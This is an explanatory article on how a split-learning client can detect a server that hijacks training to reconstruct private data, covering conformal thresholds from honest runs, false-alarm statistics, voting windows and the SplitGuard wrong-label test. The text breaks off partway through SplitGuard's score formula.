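# Detecting malicious parties in collaborative learning with thresholds learned from honest training runs

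## What is collaborative learning, and how can a dishonest party reconstruct private data?

Collaborative learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold privately. Each party computes on its own records and shares only intermediate results or proposed changes to the model. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, reserve the term for settings where the data stay private to their owner throughout, which excludes the older practice of spreading a large job over the machines of one data centre. Parties keep their records separate because of privacy law, questions of ownership and the difficulty of merging different systems. The participants may be thousands of phones with a little data each, or a few hospitals or banks with a lot.

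Hospitals are the usual example, though most of the work there is still experimental. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) cites a count of 107 health-care studies of federated learning, one of the main forms of collaborative learning. Only ten of them reported deployment across real clinical sites. The German network RACOON has its software at all 38 university hospitals, but its published federated training used six sites and 582 annotated lung scans. The FeTS project is a clear exception and trained across 71 sites on 6,314 cases.

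A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights and passes a new list to the next layer. When one party computes the lower layers and another computes the upper ones, the first party sends the second an intermediate output, called an embedding, in place of its raw data. (Many papers call it "smashed data".) Training also needs a signal in the other direction. The party with the upper layers compares the final output with the correct answer, called the label, and expresses the error as a single number, called the loss. It then sends back a gradient, a set of derivatives of the loss that shows, for each number in the embedding, which direction of change would reduce the loss and how strongly.

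The embeddings and gradients both depend on the private data, so both can leak it. In a reconstruction attack, a dishonest party tries to recover the private inputs from these signals. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists attacks that use the embeddings, attacks that use the gradients, and one that uses both.

### One training step of split learning

In split learning a client holds the data and computes the first layers, and a server computes the rest. "Server" here means the organisation that runs the machine as much as the machine. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, use a radiology centre as the client. Write $f$ for the client's layers and $g$ for the server's. One step on a batch of images $x$ with labels $y$ then runs as follows:

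1. The client computes the embedding $z = f(x)$ and sends it to the server together with the labels.
2. The server finishes the forward pass by computing the prediction $g(z)$, and then the loss $L = \ell(g(z), y)$.
3. The server works backwards through its own layers, adjusting them as it goes, until it reaches the point where the network divides. It sends the client the gradient at that point, $\partial L / \partial z$, and nothing else.
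4. The client carries the calculation on through its own layers and adjusts their weights $\theta_f$.

The last step rests on the chain rule of calculus:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_f} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_f}$$

The client can compute the second factor itself because it knows its own layers, but the server has to send the first. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo et al., 2023) explains that updating a layer takes only the gradient from the layer above and the output of the layer below. The two sides can therefore train one network without the server ever seeing $x$ or $f$, or the client ever seeing $g$. When there are several clients, they usually take turns, each starting from the weights the previous one reached.

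An embedding can contain more numbers than the picture it was computed from. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) gives the embedding size for ResNet-18, a common image network, as 4,096 numbers per picture when the pictures are in colour and measure 32 by 32 pixels. Each picture has only 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel. The embedding is therefore large enough to hold the whole image, though size alone does not prove that anyone can undo the transformation.

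In the arrangement above, the server receives the labels, which may be as sensitive as the inputs if they are, for example, diagnoses. Vepakomma and colleagues therefore also describe a label-private version, which they call U-shaped, where the client keeps the last few layers as well as the first. The server sends the output of its middle layers to the client, which finishes the prediction, computes the loss from labels it never shares, and returns a gradient to the server. The server backpropagates that gradient through the middle layers and sends the client the gradient for the first layers, as before.

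Keeping labels on the client doubles the traffic per step, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, but they consider it close to unavoidable for language models. The label for each word is the next word, so a client that shares its labels also shares its text.

### Vertical and federated learning

Vertical learning joins parties that hold different features of the same people or items. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that assesses applicants with help from a maker of wearable devices and a health centre. The insurer is the active party, which holds the labels and the model's upper layers. The other two are passive parties, which hold only features and lower layers. After the parties have matched their records, the active party announces which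 people are in the next batch. Each passive party sends its embedding for those people, and the active party joins the embeddings, computes the loss and returns to each passive party the gradient for its own embedding. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats this neural-network form as split learning applied to vertically divided data. The active party takes the server's role. One difference is that the passive parties may not know what the model is for, since the active party does not have to tell them.

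Federated learning divides the data by person or record but does not split the network. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In each round, the server picks a random share of the clients and sends them the entire current model. Each client trains the model on its own data for a while and sends back the changed weights. The server then averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more examples. Clients send no embeddings, but their updates can still leak private data. McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that in a simple model that only counts words, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words a user typed. For richer models, an attacker can use gradient inversion, which searches for inputs whose gradients match the observed ones. *Data Reconstruction*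 (2026) traces this method to work from 2019. Yu and colleagues judge federated updates less revealing than the signals in vertical learning, because each update blends many samples and steps.

### How a server takes over the client's training

In step 4 the client updates its weights using whatever gradient the server sends, which it cannot recompute because it does not have $g$. A gradient from a different loss has the same shape and fits the same formula, so the server can replace the agreed loss with its own and train the client's layers towards its own goal. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) calls this training hijacking. Keeping the labels private does not prevent it, because the gradient for the client's first layers still comes from the server. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of a robust way to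 verify the training among the limits of split learning in general.

A federated client holds the complete model and can measure its accuracy on the client's own data. Erdoğan and colleagues point out that the client will therefore notice if the model drifts away from the agreed task. A split-learning client holds only part of the model and depends on the server to report how well the full model performs.

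*Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) describes the best-known hijack, the feature-space hijacking attack. The server trains a decoder that turns embeddings of a certain form back into images. It then sends the client gradients that steer the client's layers towards producing embeddings of that form. Once they do, the server can decode whatever the client sends into approximate copies of the private images.

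Detection depends on the training goal behind those gradients. The honest loss, $\ell(g(f(x)), y)$, depends on the labels $y$, while the hijacker's goal depends only on the embedding $f(x)$ and material the server already has. So if the client changed every label in a batch, an honest server's gradients would change, but a hijacker's would not.

The attack has two requirements. The first is public data resembling the private data. To reconstruct private images of faces, for example, the server needs other images of faces. Erdoğan and colleagues write that nobody can launch the attack without such data. In practice, this requirement seems easy to meet. Pasquini and colleagues attacked a client training on celebrity portraits while the server held a different collection of faces with a much wider range of ages and ethnicities, and the reconstructions were almost as good as with matching data.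 They also removed every example of one digit from the server's set of handwritten numerals and still recovered recognisable images of that digit. The server did not need to know the design of the client's layers, or even the task.

The other requirement is time, and here the client has a chance. The attack took about 1,000 training steps to give good reconstructions of handwritten digits and of small clothing pictures, about 2,000 for characters from many alphabets, and about 3,000 for celebrity faces. For scale, one pass through 60,000 images in batches of 64 is a little over 900 steps, so the simplest data sets would hold out for roughly one pass. A client that stops before then leaves the attacker empty-handed, in the phrase of Erdoğan and colleagues. (Strictly, the server keeps the embeddings it has already received. They come from layers that did not yet fit the decoder, though other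 methods of analysis may still get something out of them.)

Pasquini and colleagues doubted that a client could detect an attack in time. They called detection a complex task because the client cannot query the full network to check whether it still serves its original purpose. In response, Erdoğan and colleagues built what they believe was the first detector for these attacks. It does not need the full network because it examines the gradients the client already receives.

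### Active and passive attacks

The hijack is an active attack because the attacker departs from the agreed procedure and changes the signals it sends. In a passive attack, the server computes every gradient honestly and only analyses what it receives, so these detectors, which watch the gradients a client receives, cannot detect it.

For some years this gap seemed modest, because passive attacks produced poor images unless the client's part of the network was shallow or unusually wide. Zhu and colleagues changed that with an attack called SDAR. They tested it on small colour photographs with the client holding 15 of the network's 20 layers, where earlier passive methods mostly failed. The mean squared error of the reconstructions was below 0.025 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, so a typical pixel was off by about 16 per cent of the brightness range. The images looked only slightly worse than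 those from the hijack, and the attack did not disturb the original training task. The server needed similar data of its own, but using a set one-twentieth the size of the client's raised the error only from about 0.021 to 0.030. In 2026, Cihangiroglu and colleagues designed their defence entirely around this kind of passive server.

Active attacks remain worth catching all the same. A client can blunt SDAR somewhat by keeping more layers, since its error grows with the depth of the client's part. Pasquini and colleagues tried their hijack at four depths and found that extra layers mainly slowed it down, with little effect on the final picture quality. (Zhu and colleagues object that the networks in those tests were wider than normal and so easier to attack.)

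### A score and a threshold

A client trying to detect a hijack receives gradients but cannot directly see the server's goal. It can compute a detection score, a number that tends to differ between honest and dishonest servers. It then needs a threshold to separate acceptable scores from suspicious ones. The client can set this threshold using scores from honest runs, in which everyone follows the agreed training procedure.

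Suppose, for illustration, that honest runs score between 0.7 and 1 and hijacked runs mostly score below 0.4. A threshold of 0.6 would then work well. Real scores vary with the data, the network and chance, so the two ranges may overlap. If an honest run scores below the threshold, the client gets a false alarm and leaves a sound collaboration. The client misses a hijack when the run scores above the threshold, and it keeps sending data to a server that is learning to decode it. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would catch more hijacks but also accuse more honest servers, and lowering it would do the reverse.

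The client also has to decide while training is under way, when it has seen few gradients and the score is noisiest. Waiting for more gradients makes the decision more reliable, but on handwritten digits an alarm at step 2,000 would come about 1,000 steps after the server could reconstruct legible images.

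## How do honest training runs become a threshold, and what errors follow?

In the example above, the threshold of 0.6 came from comparing honest and hijacked scores and picking a point between them. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which deals with false readings from street sensors, notes that people usually choose alarm thresholds by hand. A client with a set of honest runs can do better, because honest scores alone are enough to control how often the alarm goes off by mistake. They don't show how often it will catch a dishonest server.

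### The procedure

1. The client collects honest runs. In split learning it usually has to produce them itself, playing both client and server on its own machines with some of its own data, because it cannot be sure that a past run with a real server was honest.
2. It computes one detection score for each run, using exactly the rule it will use later.
3. It sorts the scores and sets the threshold at a chosen quantile. If low scores are the suspicious ones, a threshold at the 5 per cent quantile leaves 5 per cent of the honest scores below it.
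4. It tries the finished detector on fresh runs, some honest and some attacked. The share of fresh honest runs that set off the alarm estimates the false alarm rate, and the share of attacked runs that do so estimates the detection rate.

The runs in step 4 have to be new because a threshold always fits the runs used to set it. A client that sets its threshold just below the lowest honest score will get no false alarms on those runs, however poor the detector. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, list tuning thresholds on test data among ten common pitfalls and consider it one of the easier ones to fix, since it only requires a separate set of runs for tuning. Axelsson (1999) raised a similar concern in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, doubting the low false alarm rates in an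 early evaluation of network-intrusion detectors because their developers had already seen data very similar to the test data.

Some detectors must learn what honest gradients look like before they score anything, which requires an additional set of runs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states that after this learning, the detector's scoring rule must stay fixed while it scores the calibration runs and the new run. If the client calibrated on the same runs that taught the detector, those runs would look more normal than new honest runs. The threshold would then be too tight, and the detector would flag honest servers too often.

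### Why a 1 per cent false alarm rate takes 99 honest runs

A quantile estimated from only a few dozen runs is rough. Conformal prediction, a family of rank-based statistical methods, gives an exact bound instead.

Suppose the client has scores from $n$ honest runs and then starts a new run with a server that happens to be honest. Assume that the $n+1$ runs are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any outcome. Someone who saw the $n+1$ scores without their dates could not tell which was the new one. Each run is then equally likely to have the lowest score, so

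$$P(\text{new honest run scores below all } n \text{ others}) \le \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

A client that raises the alarm only when a run scores below all 99 of its calibration runs accuses an honest server at most one time in 100. The rate is exactly 1 in 100 if scores cannot tie. With 19 calibration runs, the strictest rule of this kind limits false accusations to 5 per cent, and the client can go lower only by never raising the alarm.

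The argument does not require the scores to follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, or even to be good at detecting malicious parties. If a client ignored the gradients and drew a random number as the score for each run, the false alarm rate would still be 1 per cent, and so would the detection rate.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use a more general form of the rule. They give each new case a p-value, which measures how unusual its score would be if it were honest:

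$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration scores at or below the new score}\}}{n+1}$$

The client raises the alarm when $p$ is at or below its target rate $\alpha$. With 99 runs and a target of 1 per cent, this gives the rule above. With 199 runs the new score must fall below the second lowest, and with 999 runs below the tenth lowest. The average false alarm rate is 1 per cent in all three cases.

The extra runs help because 1 per cent is only an average over calibration sets. Imagine many clients, each of which collects 99 honest runs of its own and sets its own threshold. Some of them will by chance collect no low scores, set the threshold too high and accuse honest servers too often for as long as they use it. Bates and colleagues describe the spread exactly. For continuous scores, a client's true false alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$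 is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. For 99 runs and a 1 per cent target this is Beta(1, 99), which gives a simple formula:

$$P(\text{true rate} > x) = (1-x)^{99}$$

About 37 per cent of these clients have a true rate above the 1 per cent target, about 14 per cent are above 2 per cent, and 5 per cent are above 3 per cent. The median is 0.7 per cent, slightly better than the target. The spread relative to the target shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. It is about a third with 999 honest runs, and reducing it to a tenth would take around 10,000.

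A client that wants a guarantee about its own threshold can use a stricter rule. If it sets the threshold at the lowest of 299 honest scores, the chance that its true false-alarm rate exceeds 1 per cent is $0.99^{299}$, or about 5 per cent. The average false-alarm rate falls to one in 300, but the lower threshold lets more hijacks through. Bates and colleagues work out adjustments of this kind that cover every target rate at once, and these also lose some detection power.

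### What counts as one run

A client that trains honestly for one full pass of 938 steps gets 938 gradients, but they don't count as 938 separate calibration scores because they come from a single run. They share the same starting weights and batch order, so if that run was unusually smooth, all 938 scores will be too. They also change systematically as the network learns, so the first gradient is not interchangeable with the nine-hundredth.

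Robotics has the same difficulty, since the time steps within one robot's attempt at a task depend on each other. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reduces each attempt to a single number and calibrates on those numbers, so the attempts have to be exchangeable but the time steps within them do not. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* cites a proof that conformal thresholds still carry a guarantee under many kinds of dependence, though a weaker one than the simple $1/(n+1)$.

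Rehearsing the full training 99 times would defeat the purpose of having a server, but the client only needs to rehearse the period in which it intends to decide. If that period is the first 100 steps, 99 rehearsals take 9,900 steps, or about ten and a half passes through 60,000 images. A hospital could probably run this for a small network, but a phone could not.

### Honest runs alone, or honest and attacked runs together?

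Some detectors place the threshold between honest and hijacked scores. Erdoğan and colleagues set SplitGuard's threshold at 0.9 after seeing that honest scores lay close to 1 and hijacked ones stayed below 0.8. Their later paper, *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023), fits its detector to honest gradients alone.

The choice of threshold changes which mistakes the client makes. In the earlier illustration, a threshold set from honest runs alone would be about 0.7, the lowest honest score, while one set halfway between the honest and hijacked ranges would be 0.55. The higher threshold would wrongly accuse the server in an honest run that scores 0.68, but it would also catch a new kind of attack that scores 0.6, which the lower threshold would miss.

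If the distributions of both honest and malicious scores were fully known, using both to detect attacks would clearly be better than using the honest scores alone. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) recall the classical Neyman–Pearson lemma in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. If $f_0(x)$ is the probability density of a score $x$ under normal conditions and $f_1(x)$ is its density under attack, the test that misses the fewest attacks at a given false alarm rate compares the ratio $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$ with a threshold. But $f_1$ depends on what the attacker decides to do. A client can estimate it from known attacks, but how well the resulting threshold works will depend on how closely those attacks resemble the next one.

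Calibrating on honest runs alone seems the safer default for a client that does not know what attacks it will face, because the false alarm rate then stays the same whatever the attacker does. The client still needs attacked runs for testing, because without them it could not distinguish a useful score from the random number described above.

### What a perfect test record proves

Authors of detectors often report no false alarms at all. How much this proves depends on the number of test runs. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, treat the same problem for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. If the true rate is $\pi$, the chance of seeing no events in $n$ independent trials is $(1-\pi)^n$. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance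 5 per cent:

$$\pi_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Test runs without an error | Upper 95 per cent bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut for samples larger than 30, the "rule of three", which puts the bound at about $3/n$.

The tests of SplitOut used 50 or 100 runs per setting. If a setting produced no false alarms, the true rate is probably below 6 per cent for 50 runs, or 3 per cent for 100. The same bound applies to misses, so a detector that catches all of 100 attacked runs may still miss 3 per cent of such attacks. By the exact method, two false alarms in 100 honest runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. These bounds also assume that the test runs are independent and resemble the run the client cares about. A hundred runs on one set of images with one network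 provide little evidence about error rates with another network.

### How many alarms are true?

The false alarm rate is the share of honest runs that set off the alarm. After an alarm, a client needs to know what share of alarms are true, which depends on how common dishonest servers are.

Suppose that one server in 100 is dishonest and that the detector catches every one. Among 10,000 servers, the 100 dishonest ones all set off the alarm. With a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, so do 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 100 of the 298 alarms are true, or about 34 per cent. With a false alarm rate of 14 per cent, 1,386 honest servers set off the alarm, and about 7 per cent of alarms are true. (The two rates are those that Erdoğan and colleagues measured for SplitOut on two sets of small colour photographs.) In general, if $b$ is the share of dishonest servers, $d$ the detection rate and $f$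 the false alarm rate,

$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

The false alarm rate affects the share of alarms that are true far more than the detection rate does. In the 2 per cent case, lowering the detection rate from 100 to 70 per cent reduces that share from 34 to 26 per cent. Halving the false alarm rate instead raises it to 50 per cent.

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, using the example of a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that flags all 20 of those records needs a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At one in 1,000, about 2 per cent are true, and Axelsson expected that nobody would react to the alarms at that rate. He concluded that false alarms limit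 such systems more than missed intrusions do.

People easily overlook this, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Arp and colleagues found it fully present in 3 of 30 papers from leading security conferences. When they asked the papers' authors, 77 per cent agreed that it is frequent in the field.

A split-learning client is in a somewhat better position than Axelsson's security officer, who receives alarms every day and learns to ignore them. The client receives perhaps one alarm and has to decide whether to leave. If 34 per cent of alarms are true, leaving is worthwhile when a data leak would harm the client more than about twice as much as losing an honest partner. If only 7 per cent are true, the leak would have to do about 14 times as much harm as losing the partner. Leaving may still be reasonable in that case if the data are medical records.

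If one server in 100 is dishonest, a client that wants nine in ten alarms to be true needs a false alarm rate of about 0.11 per cent. The conformal rule then requires about 890 honest calibration runs, and demonstrating the rate afterwards would take close to 2,700 test runs without a false alarm. These figures depend on the assumed share of dishonest servers. If one server in ten were dishonest, a 2 per cent false alarm rate would already make 85 per cent of alarms true. Axelsson described his own starting probabilities as subjective, and the share of dishonest servers in split learning is no easier to estimate.

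### Testing at every step

So far, the client has scored each run once and made one decision. In practice, it checks after every gradient to stop a hijack early, and each check is another chance to accuse an honest server.

If each check raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after $k$ checks is $1 - 0.99^k$. This is about 10 per cent after ten checks and 63 per cent after 100. Over a full pass of 938 steps, with one check per step, a false alarm is almost certain. Real checks overlap and depend on each other, which slows the growth, but the client cannot rely on that. The only bound that holds however the checks are related is the number of checks times the error rate of each. For that bound to be 1 per cent over the whole pass, each check could raise a false alarm only about once in 94,000 times.

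A better solution is for the client to follow each honest run from beginning to end, record the lowest score it reaches at any step, and use these minima as the calibration scores. With 99 honest runs, the threshold is the lowest of the 99 minima, and the probability that a new honest run ever falls below it is at most 1 per cent. This calculation does not need to account for the number of checks or the dependence between them.

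*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) derives this guarantee for robots, using successful attempts at a task in place of honest runs. It adds the condition that the new run is no longer than the calibration runs, so a client that calibrated on 100-step runs has no guarantee after step 100.

The method's weakness is that the noisiest moment sets the threshold for the whole run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls such a constant threshold simple but conservative. In network training, the noisiest moment is usually the start, when the weights are still close to random. One honest run with a very low score at step 3 would also lower the threshold for steps 50 and 500, where an equally low score would be a clear sign of trouble. The client can exclude the first steps, as SplitGuard does.

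The threshold can also vary with time. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a time-varying band for robot-control models. The band takes its shape from the average honest run and its width at each moment from the spread of the honest runs. A conformal quantile then sets the level so that a new honest run stays within the band from start to finish with roughly the intended probability.

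A detector can also test indefinitely, without a fixed run length. Imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and bets, before each new score, that it will look stranger than chance allows. While the scores are exchangeable, the bets are fair, so the gambler's average wealth stays at one coin. The chance of ever reaching 100 coins is therefore at most one in 100, since a greater chance would push the average above one. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) turns this into a detector, called a conformal test martingale, that raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 100. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

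This method has two drawbacks for a split-learning client. It assumes that scores are exchangeable at every step, but honest gradients drift as the network learns, so the gambler's wealth could grow even during honest training. The detector can also be slow. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives examples in which earlier detectors of this type react after long delays, and constructs a faster one.

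### Voting over a decision window

Many detectors combine recent results to make their decisions more stable. SplitOut, for instance, labels each gradient as normal or suspicious and raises an alarm when at least six of the last ten are suspicious.

Suppose that each verdict on an honest server is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least six of ten are wrong is

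$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.00015,$$

or about 0.015 per cent. The vote has reduced the error rate almost 700-fold. The benefit fades quickly as single verdicts get worse, however. If they are wrong 30 per cent of the time, the vote is wrong 4.7 per cent of the time, and if they are wrong half the time it is still wrong 38 per cent of the time.

Misses follow the same pattern, but the vote is slightly worse at avoiding them than at avoiding false alarms, because a five–five tie raises no alarm. If single verdicts miss a hijack 10 per cent of the time, the vote misses it about 0.16 per cent of the time. If they miss it half the time, the vote misses it 62 per cent of the time.

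These figures depend heavily on the verdicts being independent, which is unlikely for successive gradients from one run. Suppose that 5 per cent of honest runs are odd, perhaps because of unlucky starting weights, and that each verdict in those runs is wrong 80 per cent of the time. In the other runs, verdicts are wrong about 6.3 per cent of the time, so the overall average is still 10 per cent. The vote is now wrong about 4.8 per cent of the time, more than 300 times the figure for independent verdicts. Almost all of these errors come from the odd runs, where most of the ten verdicts are usually wrong.

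Political theorists have studied this problem by asking whether large electorates reach correct decisions. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews work since 1992 showing that the advantage of majority rule shrinks as votes become more positively dependent. It also reports Kaniovski's finding that sets of votes with identical pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. Measuring how strongly neighbouring verdicts correlate is therefore not enough to work out how often the vote will be wrong.

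Sharing a calibration set also makes the p-values dependent. If the set's scores are unusually high, every later p-value comes out too low. Bates and colleagues examine the effect on Fisher's method, a standard way of combining evidence from many p-values. With three times as many p-values as calibration scores, a test designed for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5 per cent. Their large-sample formula gives about 5.8 per cent for a window of ten p-values and 100 calibration scores, so the effect is minor in short windows but serious for a client that pools the p-values from a whole pass.

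Voting does not remove the problem of repeated testing either. A pass of 938 steps contains 929 overlapping windows of ten. Even if the verdicts are independent and each window has only a 0.015 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in the pass could be as high as 14 per cent.

The client can avoid all of these difficulties by calibrating the vote itself. For each honest run, it can record the largest number of suspicious verdicts in any window of ten and use that number as the run's score. The calibration scores then already reflect any dependence between verdicts. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* uses a similar method for the two-armed robots. It smooths each score over 50 steps, takes the maximum for each run and sets the threshold on those maxima.

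### The price of waiting

Waiting for more gradients can reduce both false alarms and misses, but it can delay detection considerably. On SplitGuard's hardest image set, replacing a quick rule with a vote cut false alarms from 90 to 11 per cent of honest runs. It also moved the average alarm in a hijacked run from 12 to 65 per cent of the way through the first pass through the training data.

The theory of sequential change detection puts a lower limit on the delay. Its standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence. Each new observation $x$ adds $\log\,(f_1(x)/f_0(x))$, which is negative on average under normal conditions and positive on average after a change. The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with a signal whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at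 observation 500, too little to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but it gives a false alarm at observation 112.

They also state how fast any method can be. Let $A$ be the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and let $D$ be the average evidence per observation after a change, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When false alarms are rare, the worst-case average delay of every method is at least about

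$$\frac{\log A}{D}.$$

For a bell-shaped score whose mean moves by $m$ standard deviations, $D = m^2/2$. The limits then come out as follows, in training steps:

| Shift in the score under attack | One false alarm per 1,000 honest steps | One per 100,000 honest steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 14 | 23 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 55 | 92 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,382 | 2,303 |

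The left column corresponds to about one false alarm per pass through 60,000 images and the right column to about one in every hundred passes. Making false alarms 100 times rarer increases the delay by only about two thirds, because the delay depends on the logarithm of $A$. How well the score separates honest from hijacked gradients matters far more. With a separation of a full standard deviation, the alarm can come within a few dozen steps. With a tenth of that separation, even the best method would on average raise the alarm too late to protect handwritten digits, which the hijack can reconstruct after about 1,000 steps. The calculation assumes independent scores and full knowledge of $f_0$ and $f_1$, neither of which a real client has.

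For the client, it makes sense to count a late alarm as a miss. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* does this for robots with a method called Learn-then-Test, which limits both the false alarm rate and the share of failures flagged too late or not at all. The method tests a range of thresholds on calibration runs and accepts only those shown to meet both limits. If several pass, it selects the one with the most early detections.

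A split-learning client could do the same with rehearsed honest and hijacked runs, counting every alarm after step 1,000 as a miss. The second limit would hold only for attacks like the rehearsed ones. Sometimes no threshold passes, and the method returns none. The client would find that out before sending the server any private data.

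## Can a client expose a dishonest server by sending some wrong labels?

Only an honest server's gradients depend on the labels, so a client can test the server by occasionally sending wrong labels and checking whether the gradients change. SplitGuard, which Erdoğan and colleagues first circulated in August 2021 and published in 2022, uses this idea to compute a detection score. The test uses up some of the client's data and time, so simpler methods are worth considering first.

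### Why accuracy checks fail

A dishonest server can pass an accuracy test in which the client sends it test examples and counts how many it gets right. The server can use the client's embeddings and labels to train the agreed upper layers separately, then answer the test with those layers while sending back gradients for a different goal. Erdoğan and colleagues conclude that a detector has to run during ordinary training, without the server's cooperation.

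A client could also test for a hijack without involving the server. It has the labels, so it can train a small classifier on the embeddings its layers produce and check how well the classifier tells, say, a three from an eight. This test would usually miss a hijack, because the hijacker needs embeddings with enough detail to reconstruct the picture, and that much detail is usually enough to classify it too.

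Erdoğan and colleagues tried a more extreme case, in which the dishonest server trained on random labels and so pushed the client's layers towards meaningless outputs. The client then fitted a linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in the embedding. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, this classifier scored 92.1 per cent after honest training and 91.5 per cent after random-label training, although the full network in the random-label case was right only 8.6 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the classifier did slightly better after random-label training (83.2 against 81.5 per cent), and on two sets of colour photographs the gap was under one point. A client relying on its own classifier would therefore not have noticed that the server was dishonest.

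### What a wrong label does to the gradient

A network that tells ones from eights might be 90 per cent sure that a picture shows a one. With the usual classification loss, the gradient at the network's output is the list of predicted probabilities minus the label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the other. If the client correctly labels the picture a one, the gradient is (0.9 − 1, 0.1 − 0) = (−0.1, 0.1). If the client labels it an eight, the gradient is (0.9 − 0, 0.1 − 1) = (0.9, −0.9), which is nine times as long and points the opposite way. Backpropagation through the server's layers blurs this difference but does not remove it.

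Erdoğan and colleagues make two claims about honest training:

- The angle between wrong-label gradients and ordinary ones is larger than the angle between two random groups of ordinary gradients.
- Wrong-label gradients are longer than ordinary ones.

Neither should hold in a hijack, where the wrong-label gradients are just another random sample of the gradients the server sends.

Both claims held on average over five honest runs on each image set, but the margins varied widely. The wrong-label angle exceeded the ordinary one by about 60° on MNIST and 30° on Fashion-MNIST, but by only about 10° on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The difference in length was also smaller on the photographs.

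This is probably because the network had learned least on the photographs. In the example above, a network that gave each digit a 50 per cent chance would produce gradients of equal length for the right and the wrong label. The test therefore gets stronger as the network learns, and a client that wants to decide early has to rely on a weaker test.

### From gradients to a score

SplitGuard adds the following steps to normal training:

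1. The client trains as usual for the first $N$ batches, because an untrained network reacts to wrong labels much as it does to right ones.
2. After that, each batch has a small chance of going out with wrong labels. In the main experiments the chance was one in ten. The client can randomise every label in such a batch or only a share of them, written $B_F$.
3. When the server's gradient arrives, the client works out the gradient for its own first layer. It puts the gradients from wrong-label batches in a set $F$. It assigns each ordinary gradient at random to one of two sets, $R_1$ and $R_2$, which together make up $R$.
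4. The client does not update its weights after a wrong-label batch, so its own layers never learn from the false labels.
5. After each wrong-label batch, it recalculates the score from all the gradients collected so far.

In the U-shaped arrangement, where the client keeps its labels, it simply uses the wrong labels when it computes the loss itself.

The score needs two measurements for a pair of sets $A$ and $B$. The first is the difference between the average lengths of their gradients:

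$$d(A,B) = \left|\,\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\lVert a\rVert - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\lVert b\rVert\,\right|$$

The second is the angle between the sum of the gradients in $A$, written $\bar A$, and the sum of those in $B$:

$$\theta(A,B) = \arccos\left(\frac{\bar A\cdot\bar B}{\lVert\bar A\rVert\,\lVert\bar B\rVert}\right)$$

The client compares $F$ with $R$, and uses the comparison of $R_1$ with $R_2$ as a baseline for how much gradients differ by chance. Write $\theta_F$ and $d_F$ for the angle and the length difference between $F$ and $R$, and $\theta_0$ and $d_0$ for the same two measurements in the baseline. The client then computes

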